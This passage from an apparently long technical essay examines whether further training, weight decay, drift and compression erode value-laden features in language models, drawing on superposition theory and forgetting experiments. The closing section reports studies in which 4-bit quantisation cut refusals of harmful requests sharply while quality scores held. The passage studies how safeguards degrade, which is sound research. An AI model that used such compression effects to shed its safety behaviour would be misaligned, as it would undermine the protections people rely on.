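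Rarity makes so little difference because the benefit of representing the feature and the harm from its spurious products both occur only when it is active. Two opposite arrows in a ReLU network behave the same way. In the pentagon, however, common features caused false readings in the output of a rare one. The squaring network has no equivalent effect, so it may understate the danger to a feature that becomes rarer than the rest.

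The number of competitors can also overstate the competition when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues point out that a linear network can perfectly reconstruct any number of features if they vary along no more independent directions than the layer has dimensions. They also trained ReLU networks on 12 features with correlations arranged in a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks placed all 12 around a circle instead of dropping some. With six or more, they arranged the features in opposite pairs.

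Many of the features that are useful for programming probably tend to occur together, such as those for a failing test, an error message and a wrong variable name. A hundred such features might take up no more room than a handful of independent ones, so the features that training adds could put much less pressure on the others than their number suggests.

The example also assumes a supervised loss, where every input has a known correct output, but a reward determines a feature's importance only indirectly. Finally, the formula describes an optimal network, which further training of an existing network may not produce.

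### How the two toy networks differ

Scherlis and colleagues compared their network with Elhage and colleagues' storage network by drawing *phase diagrams*, which map how much capacity one feature gets at each combination of relative importance and sparsity. They used six features and tried squaring, ReLU and GELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) as activation functions. They gave the storage network either three or five dimensions.

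The diagrams show the same general pattern. A feature that is much more important than the others gets its own dimension, and one that is much less important gets none. Between these extremes, features share dimensions, but only when they are sparse enough.

Inside that region, capacity in the squaring network rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the feature becomes more important, while in the storage network it stays close to 1/2 over a large area. Features in the storage network also share dimensions over a wider range of importance. With six features in three dimensions, a feature can still share a dimension when it is orders of magnitude more important than any other. In the squaring network, the formula gives such a feature a whole dimension once its $v$ is more than 2.5 times that of the others. The storage network's range is no longer unusually wide when it has five dimensions for the six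 features.

The plateau at 1/2 comes from pairs of features that point in opposite directions. Scherlis and colleagues show that any arrangement that uses the whole budget consists of groups of arrows at right angles to each other. The arrows in each group are spread evenly over its dimensions, and their capacities add up to the number of those dimensions. Their network puts all the sharing features into one large group, so each can have any fraction of a dimension. The storage network forms many small groups, which allow only certain fractions. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per represented feature tended to stay at 1 and at 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity. Ivanov and colleagues prove that in this toy model, using up all the capacity forces features into separate groups of this kind.

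Features in different groups do not interfere, so a new task feature would take capacity only from features in the group it joined, if the other groups did not change. In a layer with many small groups, whether a value-laden feature lost capacity would depend partly on which groups the new features joined.

The crowding example also comes out differently in the storage network, whose 10 dimensions can hold 20 features in opposite pairs. When features are active 6 percent of the time, the earlier calculation for two opposite arrows gives an importance threshold of about 0.032 for a feature to be worth storing. A value-laden feature with an importance of 0.1 can therefore keep half a dimension with as many as 19 competitors, whereas the squaring network drops it at 15. But if we match the two networks by how much the loss rises when the feature is missing, its importance in the storage network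 is only 0.01, and the network drops it at 10 competitors. When features are active 0.6 percent of the time, the threshold falls to 0.003, and the feature survives at either importance.

A very small share of capacity also seems less stable in the storage network than in the squaring network. When features are sparse and equally important, the squaring network gives each of them the same fraction, $D/N$, however many there are. The narrow ReLU networks of Guo and colleagues dropped some features even then, perhaps because a short arrow in a crowded layer adds more error than it removes, as in the pentagon calculation. A value-laden feature in such a layer would probably keep a substantial share until the best arrangement changed and then lose all of it, rather than fade through the small fractions in the table.

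## Does a trained network lose a feature that new training does not use?

The calculations so far describe the best arrangement of arrows, but a language model already has an arrangement when it starts reinforcement learning. Training then changes the weights in small steps that each tend to reduce the current error. A feature disappears only if those steps turn or shrink its arrow.

If one of the pentagon's five features stops occurring, the best arrangement for the other four is two opposite pairs. A feature that is never active doesn't interfere with the others, so they can move into that arrangement while the fifth arrow stays where it is. If that arrow keeps its full length, its allocated capacity falls only from 2/5 to 1/3 (calculated from the definition).

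In the storage network of Elhage and colleagues, new training would still tend to move the fifth arrow. The network uses the same arrow to write a feature into the layer and to read it out, so the other four features still cause false readings in the fifth output. Training can reduce these by moving the arrow or by making the output's bias more negative. Once the bias keeps the output at zero, training no longer moves the arrow, and the layer still encodes the feature even though the network no longer outputs it.

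### A model that separates writing from reading

Masip and colleagues study further training in what they call the *feature-reader model*. As in the storage network, the layer adds up the feature vectors $\phi_i$, each scaled by its feature's value $f_i$. But a separate vector $w$, called a *probe*, reads the layer and produces a single prediction:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot \sum_i f_i \phi_i$$

The probe stands for whatever later computation uses the layer. The network first learns task A with one probe. It then gets a new probe for task B, and training on B adjusts both the new probe and the feature vectors. When those vectors rotate or change length, this can cause overlap, fading or readout misalignment.

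Three quantities determine how the arrow for feature $i$ moves during task B:

- The alignment $\gamma_i = w \cdot \phi_i$ is how strongly the new probe responds to the feature.
- The contribution $\beta_i$ is the average of $y f_i$, where $y$ is the correct output. It measures how well the feature predicts that output.
- The co-activation $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the average of $f_i f_j$, which is large if features $i$ and $j$ are often active together.

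With step size $\eta$, the average change in one step of gradient descent is

$$\Delta \phi_i = -\eta \left( \sum_j \gamma_j \Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i \right) w$$

The expression in brackets is the average product of the prediction error, $\hat{y} - y$, and the feature's value. So the arrow moves if the predictions tend to be too high or too low when the feature is active, and it always moves along the probe's direction.

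If feature $i$ is never active in task B, then $f_i$ is zero on every input, so its co-activations and its contribution are also zero, and training does not move its arrow. This is the best case for the old feature, and it contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis, in which training removes a feature because the new task does not use it.

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) get the same result for a two-layer linear network trained on three tasks in succession. Features that the last task does not activate receive no gradient and keep their strength, while training overwrites shared features on which the tasks conflict.

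They also prove that a feature with zero strength at the start of the second task stays at zero. The reason is easiest to see if the feature's strength is the product $ab$ of one weight in each layer. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$, so if both are zero, neither moves, even if the feature would be very useful. Training can therefore fail to create a useful feature as well as fail to remove a useless one. (The weights in a real network are rarely exactly zero.)

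Feng and colleagues use this to explain an experiment with language models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Mixing some of the data for a later training stage into pretraining helped the models retain what they learned from that data when they were fine-tuned again afterwards. In the smaller models, this was true even when the mixing made almost no difference to performance before the final fine-tuning. On their account, early exposure gives the model specialised features that the last task doesn't affect. If concern for people has such features, learning them in pretraining would help them survive.

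### Active but irrelevant

A feature that is active in the new task has no such protection. If the task uses the feature in the same way as before, its arrow tends to stay or grow. If the task requires the feature to have the opposite effect on the output, the predictions are badly wrong whenever it is active, and training moves its arrow a lot. If the feature is active but doesn't help predict the correct output, any response to it is noise, which training reduces, and nothing in the training keeps its arrow separate from those of other features.

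Suppose feature $i$ is only ever active alone during task B, and the correct output is then always zero. The change in its arrow is $-\eta \gamma_i \Sigma_{ii} w$. If the probe stays fixed, this shrinks the part of the arrow that lies along the probe until $\gamma_i$ is zero, and does not change the rest. For example, an arrow of length one that starts at 45 degrees to the probe ends up at right angles to it, with length 0.71, so the network no longer responds to the feature but still encodes it.

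More probes make this worse, because each one removes the part of the arrow that lies along its own direction. In a layer with 20 dimensions, five fixed probes in independent directions would remove a quarter of the squared length of a randomly oriented arrow on average. Twenty would remove the whole arrow. This simplifies a more general argument by Masip and colleagues that adding probes leaves fewer directions in which an irrelevant feature is unaffected. The effect could matter a lot in a language model, where many later neurons and attention heads read each layer. However, a neuron or head causes training to shrink the feature only if it responds to the feature and that response increases the error.

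The equation also implies that a rare feature changes slowly. Both $\Sigma_{ij}$ and $\beta_i$ are averages over all inputs, so if a feature is active on 0.1 percent of inputs instead of 10 percent, its arrow moves at a hundredth of the speed, all else equal. Training therefore takes longer to remove a rare feature, even though the feature is less worth keeping in the best arrangement.

A feature that represents harm to people would therefore be safe from this mechanism if it were never active during programming exercises. It would be more at risk if it were often active, for example because the programs handle medical records, but did not affect whether the tests passed.

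Rarity protects a feature less under Adam, a common training algorithm that Masip and colleagues use in their experiments. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a small but steady gradient can move a parameter almost as fast as a large one. In the feature-reader model, every feature has its own parameters, so this rescaling can cancel much of the effect of rarity. In a large model, many features share each weight, so the common features probably determine most of the scaling and a rare feature's gradient stays comparatively small. A feature that is never active gets no gradient of its own under either algorithm.

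Unlike the feature-reader model, a language model also uses the same output layer for every task. Masip and colleagues analyze the case where tasks share their probes and every old output should be zero during the new task. Training then also pushes old features that are active on the new inputs away from the old probes. With squared error, the strength of this push depends on how strongly the old outputs respond. With cross-entropy, the usual pretraining loss for language models, it depends on the probability that the network gives to the old answers, so the push almost disappears if that probability is very low on the new inputs.

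### Five tasks in a row

Masip and colleagues tested these predictions by training a feature-reader network on five regression tasks in sequence. The network had 80 features, 20 dimensions and five probes per task. Each feature was active on 10 percent of inputs unless they switched it off. They trained the network on each task for 10,000 passes through the data and averaged the results over five runs.

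In one condition, each task had its own features and the others were switched off. In another, all features were active in every task, but each task's correct output depended on only some of them. The second condition caused much more forgetting. The feature vectors for earlier tasks became shorter and overlapped more, as the theory predicts for features that are active but irrelevant. Adding probes made both effects stronger.

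Another experiment varied how many features the tasks shared and whether those features contributed in the same way. When the tasks shared no features, there was almost no forgetting. When they shared all of them, the old tasks lost on average 21 percent of their original accuracy if the features contributed in the same way, 33 percent if they contributed in opposite ways, and 36 percent if the old features were uninformative. The difference between the last two is small for five runs, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that uninformative features cause more forgetting than features with opposite contributions.

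The forgetting also had different causes in the two cases. When the contributions were the same, a newly fitted probe recovered almost everything, because the arrows had grown longer and the old probe was still fitted to their earlier length. When the contributions were opposite, even a new probe was 16 percent less accurate than before, although the arrows had grown by about 44 percent. Masip and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to a rearrangement of the arrows, after which errors from overlapping features no longer cancelled out.

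Adding layers to the encoder (the part that writes the features) made forgetting worse, even though the new layers had no nonlinearities and so did not let the network represent anything new. When all features were active in every task, the older features lost most of their capacity. Some forgetting occurred even when each task had separate features, mainly because the arrows representing the features grew longer, which made the old probes inaccurate.

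The likely reason is that each arrow in a deep network is the product of weights in several layers, and other features use those weights too. An update for one feature can therefore move the arrow of another feature that is inactive. Masip and colleagues conjecture that shrinking is the more likely result under pressure. Keeping an arrow's direction requires the layers to stay coordinated, while a change in any one layer can shorten it.

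### Weight decay shrinks what training does not renew

Many training algorithms also use *weight decay*, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay coefficient $\lambda$, that number is $1 - \eta\lambda$. A weight that gets no gradient then shrinks, after $T$ steps, to a fraction

$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^T \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}$$

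of its original size. Weight decay affects all features, but training keeps restoring the ones that reduce the loss. An unused feature has nothing to restore it, so it fades relative to the others. Masip and colleagues therefore list weight decay as an exception to their best case.

How much capacity the feature loses depends on how crowded the layer is. For an arrow of length $a$, the definition of allocated capacity becomes

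$$C = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + s}$$

where $s$ adds up the squared lengths of the other arrows' projections onto its direction. In the pentagon, $s = 1.5$. Halving the length of one arrow reduces its capacity from 0.4 to 0.14, and shortening it to a tenth reduces it to 0.007.

Weight decay could erase an unused feature during a long run at a high learning rate, but would hardly affect it during a short run at a low one. The speed of decay depends on $\eta\lambda$, the product of the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.0003, an unused weight loses half its size in about 23,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.000001, this takes about 7 million steps, and 10,000 steps would shrink the weight by only 0.1 percent. An arrow that is the product of unused weights in three layers would fade three times as fast.

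In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how weight decay affects forgetting in a language model with 124 million parameters. They included test questions in its training text up to 144 times each, then continued training on other text with four different decay coefficients. Stronger decay made the model forget the questions faster. Forgetting took from about 120 to 62,500 steps and was slowest at a coefficient of 0.1. It was always faster than the formula for decay alone would predict, and the model also forgot without any weight decay, so something else must contribute to forgetting.

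They also applied the formula to the training schedules of larger models. In OLMo-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, the direct contribution of the updates from the first 40 percent of training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. The same was true of the updates from the first 10 percent of Llama 3 405B's training, assuming a coefficient of 0.1. Both models can still form sentences, presumably because later text kept using the features that early text had created. Later training does not renew a memorised test question in this way, and it would not renew a value-laden feature that became useless after pretraining.

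*Learning to Forget* (2026) proposes a method that learns a separate decay rate for each weight, whereas ordinary weight decay uses the same coefficient for all the weights it applies to. On a simple linear problem, the method learned different rates for relevant and irrelevant features. In reinforcement learning, such a method could make an unused value-laden feature fade faster if the reward alone determined which features counted as relevant.

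### Losing a feature by drift

Even without weight decay, a network can gradually lose an unused feature because that feature shares weights with features in use. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tested this with small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The transformers had about 12.6 million parameters and learned an artificial grammar. Each symbol in the grammar could expand into any of several pairs of lower-level symbols, and four rounds of expansion produced a sequence of 16 tokens.

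After pretraining, the networks were trained further on sequences that used only half of the alternatives. They quickly stopped producing the omitted ones. But when an omitted alternative appeared earlier in a sequence, the networks still treated it as equivalent to the remaining ones and used it to predict the next token correctly. This ability began to fail only after orders of magnitude more training.

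Luo and colleagues explain the delay by how updates add up. If the gradient consistently points in one direction, the total change in a weight grows in proportion to $\eta t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the number of steps. If the updates point in random directions, most of them cancel and the change grows in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to reach a given amount of change is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for consistent updates and $1/\eta^2$ for random ones. They trained at three learning rates and found that the time for the output to change scaled as $1/\eta$, while the time for the representation to be lost scaled as $1/\eta^2$.

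Another test used a loss function that stopped lowering the probability of alternatives that were already very unlikely. The representations faded just as fast as before, so the continued suppression of the deleted alternatives was not the cause. Adding weight decay made the representations disappear earlier if the decay was faster than the drift.

This is strong evidence that a network can lose an unused feature long after its behaviour has adapted. But competition for capacity does not explain the loss, because the new training data contained nothing new to represent. An unused feature could drift away even in a layer with plenty of spare capacity.

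Weight decay and drift also depend differently on the learning rate. According to the rules that Luo and colleagues found, if the rate is 100 times lower, weight decay takes 100 times as many steps to shrink a weight by the same amount, but drift takes 10,000 times as many to move it equally far. Weight decay might therefore become the greater danger to an unused feature at the low learning rates that developers often use after pretraining.

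Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a transformer that learned English and French and then trained on English only. It almost stopped producing French well before 100 steps, and its representations of French began to degrade after about 100, so the delay between the two can be short. The model recovered French immediately when they added French text back before the degradation began, but much more slowly when they added it later. They did not study reinforcement learning, whose updates might be more or less noisy.

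### A network that learns to recognise images

In the feature-reader model, the features are known in advance. Masip and colleagues also looked for fading in a six-layer Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network that divides a picture into patches. It represented each patch with 128 numbers. They trained the network on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten kinds of object into five tasks. The first task was to distinguish dogs from trucks, and the second was to distinguish cats from automobiles. Each task had its own output layer, and they repeated the sequence with four random seeds.

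They used crosscoders to estimate the features and tracked the five most important ones for each task. As the network learned new tasks, its accuracy on old ones fell. In the last layer, the vectors for these features became shorter, but the overlap between their directions hardly changed. They had switched off weight decay, so the shortening must have come from the training itself.

The features had remained active in later tasks while their contribution to the correct answer changed, which, according to the theory, puts features at risk. Several seemed to represent backgrounds such as grass or asphalt, which appear in pictures of many different objects. The experiment does not test what happens to features that later training never activates.

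Masip and colleagues tested whether the old output layers were just reading along the wrong directions by building new ones from the current feature vectors, each weighted by its feature's original importance. This recovered the accuracy on the first task, which shared features with the second, but helped only a little on the others. The researchers concluded that fading was the main problem. But an output layer trained on the old images might have recovered more, since a crosscoder only approximates the features that the network uses.

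A feature could also fade in the last layer without being lost from the whole network. In the two earlier layers examined, the arrows became longer and the features gained capacity. In the last layer, one feature that seemed to represent a flat surface, such as a floor, mattered for the first task but had faded by the fifth task. By then, a similar feature was important in a middle layer. Looking at only one layer could therefore exaggerate the loss.

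When Masip and colleagues repeated the experiment with one output layer for all ten classes, the features' lengths fell less and their overlap increased more. This setup is closer to a language model, which has a single output layer, so fading might not be the main form of damage in language models. They call their results preliminary. The crosscoder could list only 192 features for a layer with 128 dimensions, and ten kinds of object may not have filled the layer's capacity. The experiment shows that further training can make features fade in a real network, but it does not establish that a shortage of capacity caused the fading.

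### Weak and overlapping features

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues came closer to testing capacity competition in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) by deliberately making the network too narrow. They used a random, fixed network to turn lists of features into artificial signals, and a fixed rule to assign each list to a class. They then trained another network to recover the class from the signal. In two of their settings, there were 50 features and 25 classes, and the signal had to pass through a layer with only nine or five dimensions.

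The network learned a sequence of tasks, each with its own set of features. During later tasks, it was also trained on some stored examples from earlier ones, a safeguard called replay. Old features were therefore still active occasionally, so they were more like rare features than features that never occur.

Because the features were known, the experimenters could present each one alone and measure the arrow it produced. They recorded its length, $R$, and its overlap with the other arrows, $S$, which is the same sum as $s$ in the formula for a fading arrow. They then looked for an equation that predicts how fast the length changes:

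$$\frac{dR}{dt} = g(R, S, t_{\text{since}})$$

Here $t_{\text{since}}$ is the time since the feature first appeared in training. The method used to find $g$ starts with many possible terms and keeps the few that best fit the data.

Features with short arrows and a lot of overlap shrank fastest. Those with long arrows were much more stable, even when they overlapped just as much. New features were also more fragile than older ones. Allocated capacity equals $R^2/(R^2 + S)$, so a feature with a short arrow and a lot of overlap has little capacity. This suggests that a feature that has already lost capacity is more likely to lose the rest.

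The survival of a value-laden feature would then depend largely on its strength at the end of pretraining. If the model had often used the feature to predict text, and so represented it with a long vector, it could persist for some time as new task features grew. If it started out weak, a modest increase in overlap with other features might start its decline.

The fitted equation does not deserve much weight, for several reasons. It could include terms up to the tenth power, and such equations can behave erratically where data are sparse. Wasilewski and colleagues report that the terms changed from run to run, although the main pattern remained. They also measured the length of the arrows rather than the network's accuracy on its tasks, and an arrow can shrink without affecting the output if later layers compensate.

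The tasks shared no features, so the experiment leaves out the case that did the most damage in the feature-reader model, where an old feature remains active but no longer helps. All features were also equally sparse. Making them all sparser increased their overlap but also tended to make their arrows stronger, so it did not necessarily cause more forgetting. The hypothesis about values concerns a feature that becomes rarer than the rest. Wasilewski and colleagues list whether rarely used features suffer more forgetting as a question for future work.

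### Tests of rarity

No published experiment appears to have made one feature of a trained network rarer while leaving the others unchanged, then tracked that feature's arrow. Two studies of language models come close in different ways.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) sorts the features of language models by how often they are active and compares how many survive pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. In all three model families tested, the rarest fifth survived much better than the most frequent fifth, except when pruning was so severe that almost no features survived. This may be because common features depend on weights that many other features use, while rare ones depend on more specialised weights. The result counts against the idea that rare features are always the most fragile. But pruning adds no new features to compete with the old ones, so the result is little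 evidence about the effects of further training.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studies further training directly, but it tracks facts instead of features, namely the identifiers of biological terms in a standard catalogue. The model knew 43 of these facts before fine-tuning and began to get 24 of them wrong during it. The frequency of a term or its identifier in other text did not significantly predict which facts the model lost. The model was much more likely to lose facts that the fine-tuning data left out than facts it included.

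Shared features could explain this apparent contradiction of the rule that unused features receive no gradient. All these facts have the same form, so recalling one identifier probably uses many of the same features as recalling another. Training on some of the facts could therefore overwrite what the model needed for the rest, as can happen when two tasks require different changes to the features they share. With only 43 facts, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of frequency.

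## Are large language models short of capacity, and what do they lose when it is cut?

In the toy networks, a rare feature stopped being represented only when the layer was crowded. Whether a large language model is crowded depends on which kind of capacity we mean. Its *width*, the number of dimensions in a layer, limits how many features can be active together before their readings get too noisy. Its *parameter count*, the number of weights, limits how many features it can compute. The parameters also store facts, and researchers measure this storage in bits. A model could reach its limit for storing facts and still have plenty of room for new feature directions.

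### Missing features or noisy ones

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore distinguish two ways for a layer to cope with more features than dimensions. In *weak superposition*, the layer represents only the most frequent features. In *strong superposition*, it represents nearly all of them, with overlapping arrows. The researchers produced both in a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues by changing the weight decay. Ordinary weight decay led to weak superposition if it was strong enough, while a term that pushed every arrow towards length one led to strong superposition.

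Extra width reduces the loss much more in the strong regime than in the weak one. In the weak regime, the loss comes from missing features, and each added dimension lets the model represent one more feature, rarer than the last. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{1.2}$, the loss falls roughly as $1/m^{0.2}$, where $m$ is the width, so doubling the width reduces it by about 13 percent. In the strong regime, the loss comes from interference. The squared overlap between two typical arrows is about $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the loss. This scaling in the strong regime held for many frequency distributions, as long as a few features were not far more common than the rest.

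Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature. Each token's vector was the matching row of the model's last matrix, which turns activations into predictions of the next token. These models have to fit more than fifty thousand tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions.

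Every token had a vector of non-zero length, and the average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the prediction loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the toy network's prediction for strong superposition. The researchers concluded that language models are in strong superposition.

If so, crowding should make features noisier before it makes any of them vanish. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, and 100 features are active at full strength, each with an arrow of length one. The reading for an absent feature should be 0, but the active features add a typical error of $\sqrt{100/4096}$, about 0.16. If further training doubled the number of features active at once, the error in every reading would rise to 0.22 without any feature having to disappear.

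However, the noise affects some features more than others. In the toy network, roughly $m^2/2$ features had long arrows with small overlaps. The remaining, rarer features had shorter arrows that overlapped much more, and in some networks these arrows pointed in almost the same direction. A rare feature could therefore become hard to tell apart from other rare features while its arrow was still far from length zero.

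For a width of 4,096, $m^2/2$ is about 8.4 million, far more than the number of tokens. The number of abstract features might exceed 8.4 million. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say they train dictionaries with tens of millions of features and worry that they will eventually need billions. Those dictionaries cover more than one layer, and $m^2/2$ isn't a hard limit, so this comparison can't show whether rare concepts are squeezed together in real models.

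### Do tokens tell us about concepts?

The measurements on tokens are limited evidence about concepts such as harm, because the last matrix has a row for every token by design, but the model has no reserved place for an abstract feature. Liu, Liu and Gore also suggest that the usual pretraining loss favours a non-zero vector even for an unimportant token, because a vector that points away from the others keeps the token's probability low. A non-zero length therefore doesn't show that the model represents a rare token well.

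The overlaps are also inconclusive, because arrows in random directions would have the same average squared overlap of $1/m$. The result suggests that the tokens are spread over all the dimensions, which would be true with or without careful packing.

The loss is better evidence because it covers everything that helps predict text, including abstract concepts. If language models left out most of the features they could use, extra width should help them less than it does. But wider models are usually deeper too, and depth also reduces the loss. Liu, Liu and Gore had to assume that the loss from processing falls about as fast as the loss from representation. A model could also lack many very rare features without much effect on its average loss.

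Large language models are therefore more likely to be in strong superposition than weak, but these measurements don't rule out that a model drops its rarest concepts. Training could also change the regime, since weight decay alone switched the toy network from strong to weak superposition, although each network in those experiments was trained from scratch.

### Reading many features at once

How many features can a layer hold if later layers have to read all of them accurately? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove bounds for the case where at most $k$ of $n$ features are active at once and each reading is a weighted sum of the activations. A width of order

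$$k^2 \log n$$

is enough to keep every error below a fixed limit, and no arrangement can do much better.

The number of stored features has little effect on the width this formula requires. Squaring that number only doubles the width, whereas doubling the number of *active* features, $k$, quadruples it. The formula contains $k^2$ because it covers the worst case, in which all $k$ active features shift a reading in the same direction. Each overlap then has to be smaller than about $1/k$, which requires a width of order $k^2$. If the errors mostly cancel, as in the calculation with 100 active features, a width proportional to $k$ keeps the typical error constant.

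A more elaborate method could recover the features from a width of order $k \log(n/k)$, but it must solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a single step of a neural network cannot do. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and an activation function to each reading helps little.

The number of competing features active at once matters most, as in the squaring network of Scherlis and colleagues. A thousand features for different programming libraries would cause little interference if each program used only a few of them.

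Garg and colleagues also point out that two feature vectors can lie close together without interfering if the network reads one feature along a direction nearly at right angles to the other's vector. For example, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" can overlap if the presence of "happy" barely changes the network's reading of "cat". Allocated capacity, as defined earlier, depends only on the overlaps between feature vectors, so it can overstate the interference in a network that reads and writes along different directions. Using different directions doesn't remove the need for a width of order $k^2$, however, because the lower bound already allows for it.

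### Computing features takes more room than storing them

A model has to compute a value-laden feature from other features rather than read it directly from the input. To represent that a plan would hurt someone, for example, it has to combine features for what the plan does, who is affected and what they would suffer. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines *computing in superposition* as producing more features in a layer than the layer has neurons.

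Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network of width $d$ can emulate a circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, if each part of the circuit depends on few others and few parts are active at once. For a width of 4,096, $d^{1.5}$ is about 262,000 (the exact result includes further factors). This is far more than one feature per neuron, but far fewer than the number of features a layer can store, which can grow exponentially with its width.

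Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, computing $n$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$ neurons and $n \log n$ parameters. Only representing the features can take as few as $\log n$ neurons. They conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of how many features it computes.

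At this limit, a network therefore needs slightly more than twice the parameters to compute twice as many features. No one seems to know whether large language models are near it. If they are, features would compete for the weights that compute them, even in a layer with plenty of free directions. Task training might then reuse the weights that compute a feature for recognising harm, and that feature would become less accurate or stop responding to difficult cases.

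Crowded features also create unwanted connections. If two layers both have features in superposition, the network can't set the connection between each pair of features independently. All these connections share a smaller set of weights, so some pairs end up connected as a side effect. Olah, Turner and Conerly call these unwanted connections *interference weights* and find that they do not reduce the loss and may increase it.

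Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The connections that the task needed were consistent across the two networks, but the accidental ones, called interference weights, were unrelated. In more realistic cases, useful and accidental connections can be equally strong, which makes them hard to separate. A programming feature could slightly activate or weaken a harm feature for no reason to do with harm. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less for alignment than useful connections, but they are not fully convinced, and they ask readers to place little confidence in the whole note.

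### Are language models full of facts?

Researchers can measure stored facts more directly than features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies in which birthplaces, employers and other details were random, so they could calculate the minimum number of bits a model needed to recall the details as accurately as it did. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

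In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of tokens instead, so there were no patterns to learn. Models with up to 20 million parameters stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and larger datasets did not raise this figure. Doubling the memory for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

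Estimates of how much a model can store per parameter depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for memorising random labels, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. Fine-tuning can also store information in new parameters. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2 bits per parameter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged.

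By this measure, large models are probably full. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about one bit for every 520 tokens. But running out of this kind of storage may favour general features. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on real text, the models memorised passages until they reached capacity, then began to rely on patterns shared by many passages. A feature that represents harm to people captures such a pattern, so there is reason to expect a full model to keep it during pretraining.

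An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li comes closer to testing competition between useful and useless material. They mixed the biographies with junk text, using seven junk tokens for every useful one. Models trained on each useful fact 100 times then stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. More repetition reduced the loss to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000.

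A lack of room cannot explain most of this loss, even though it looks like the displacement of rare information. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful passage, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models had the same number of parameters with and without the token, so they must have had room for ten times as much useful knowledge as they had learned without it. They had failed to learn the rest because the junk interfered with training. The useful facts and the junk were also mixed from the start, so we cannot infer from the experiment whether new material would displace knowledge that a model already has.

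### Cutting capacity on purpose

Compression reduces the capacity of a trained model. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits, and *pruning* sets some weights to zero. If a model holds its rare or value-laden features only weakly, these should be among the first to fail. Neither method makes a layer narrower, so both test a shortage of parameters rather than of width. *Distillation*, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can also reduce width. But it replaces the original training, so the cause of any loss is harder to identify.

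Allen-Zhu and Li compressed models that already held as many facts as they could. Reducing each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce their stored knowledge, but reducing it to 4 bits cut that knowledge from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. An ordinary method of compression can therefore remove about two thirds of a full model's facts.

Average accuracy can hide losses in individual cases. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) introduced a way to find these losses in image classifiers. The method compares a group of pruned networks with a group of unpruned ones and picks out every image for which the most common predicted label differs between the groups.

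Compression can also change many of a language model's answers with little change in its average score. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which quantisation switched 5 to 13.6 percent of answers between correct and incorrect, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who compared 50 quantised models on 13 tests of social bias. Up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones. We'd expect this if compression mainly added noise, since noise changes decisions that were already close.

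### Refusals after quantisation

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is only a rough stand-in for concern about people, but it is easy to count. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters in several compressed formats. In 7 of the 11 versions compressed to 4 bits with the methods AWQ and GPTQ, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while scores for the quality of ordinary text stayed about the same or improved. The largest drop was in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

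The table shows the largest change in refusals for each format. A language model classified each response as a refusal or not, so the figures differ somewhat from the direct counts.

| Format | Nominal bits per weight | Models tested | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
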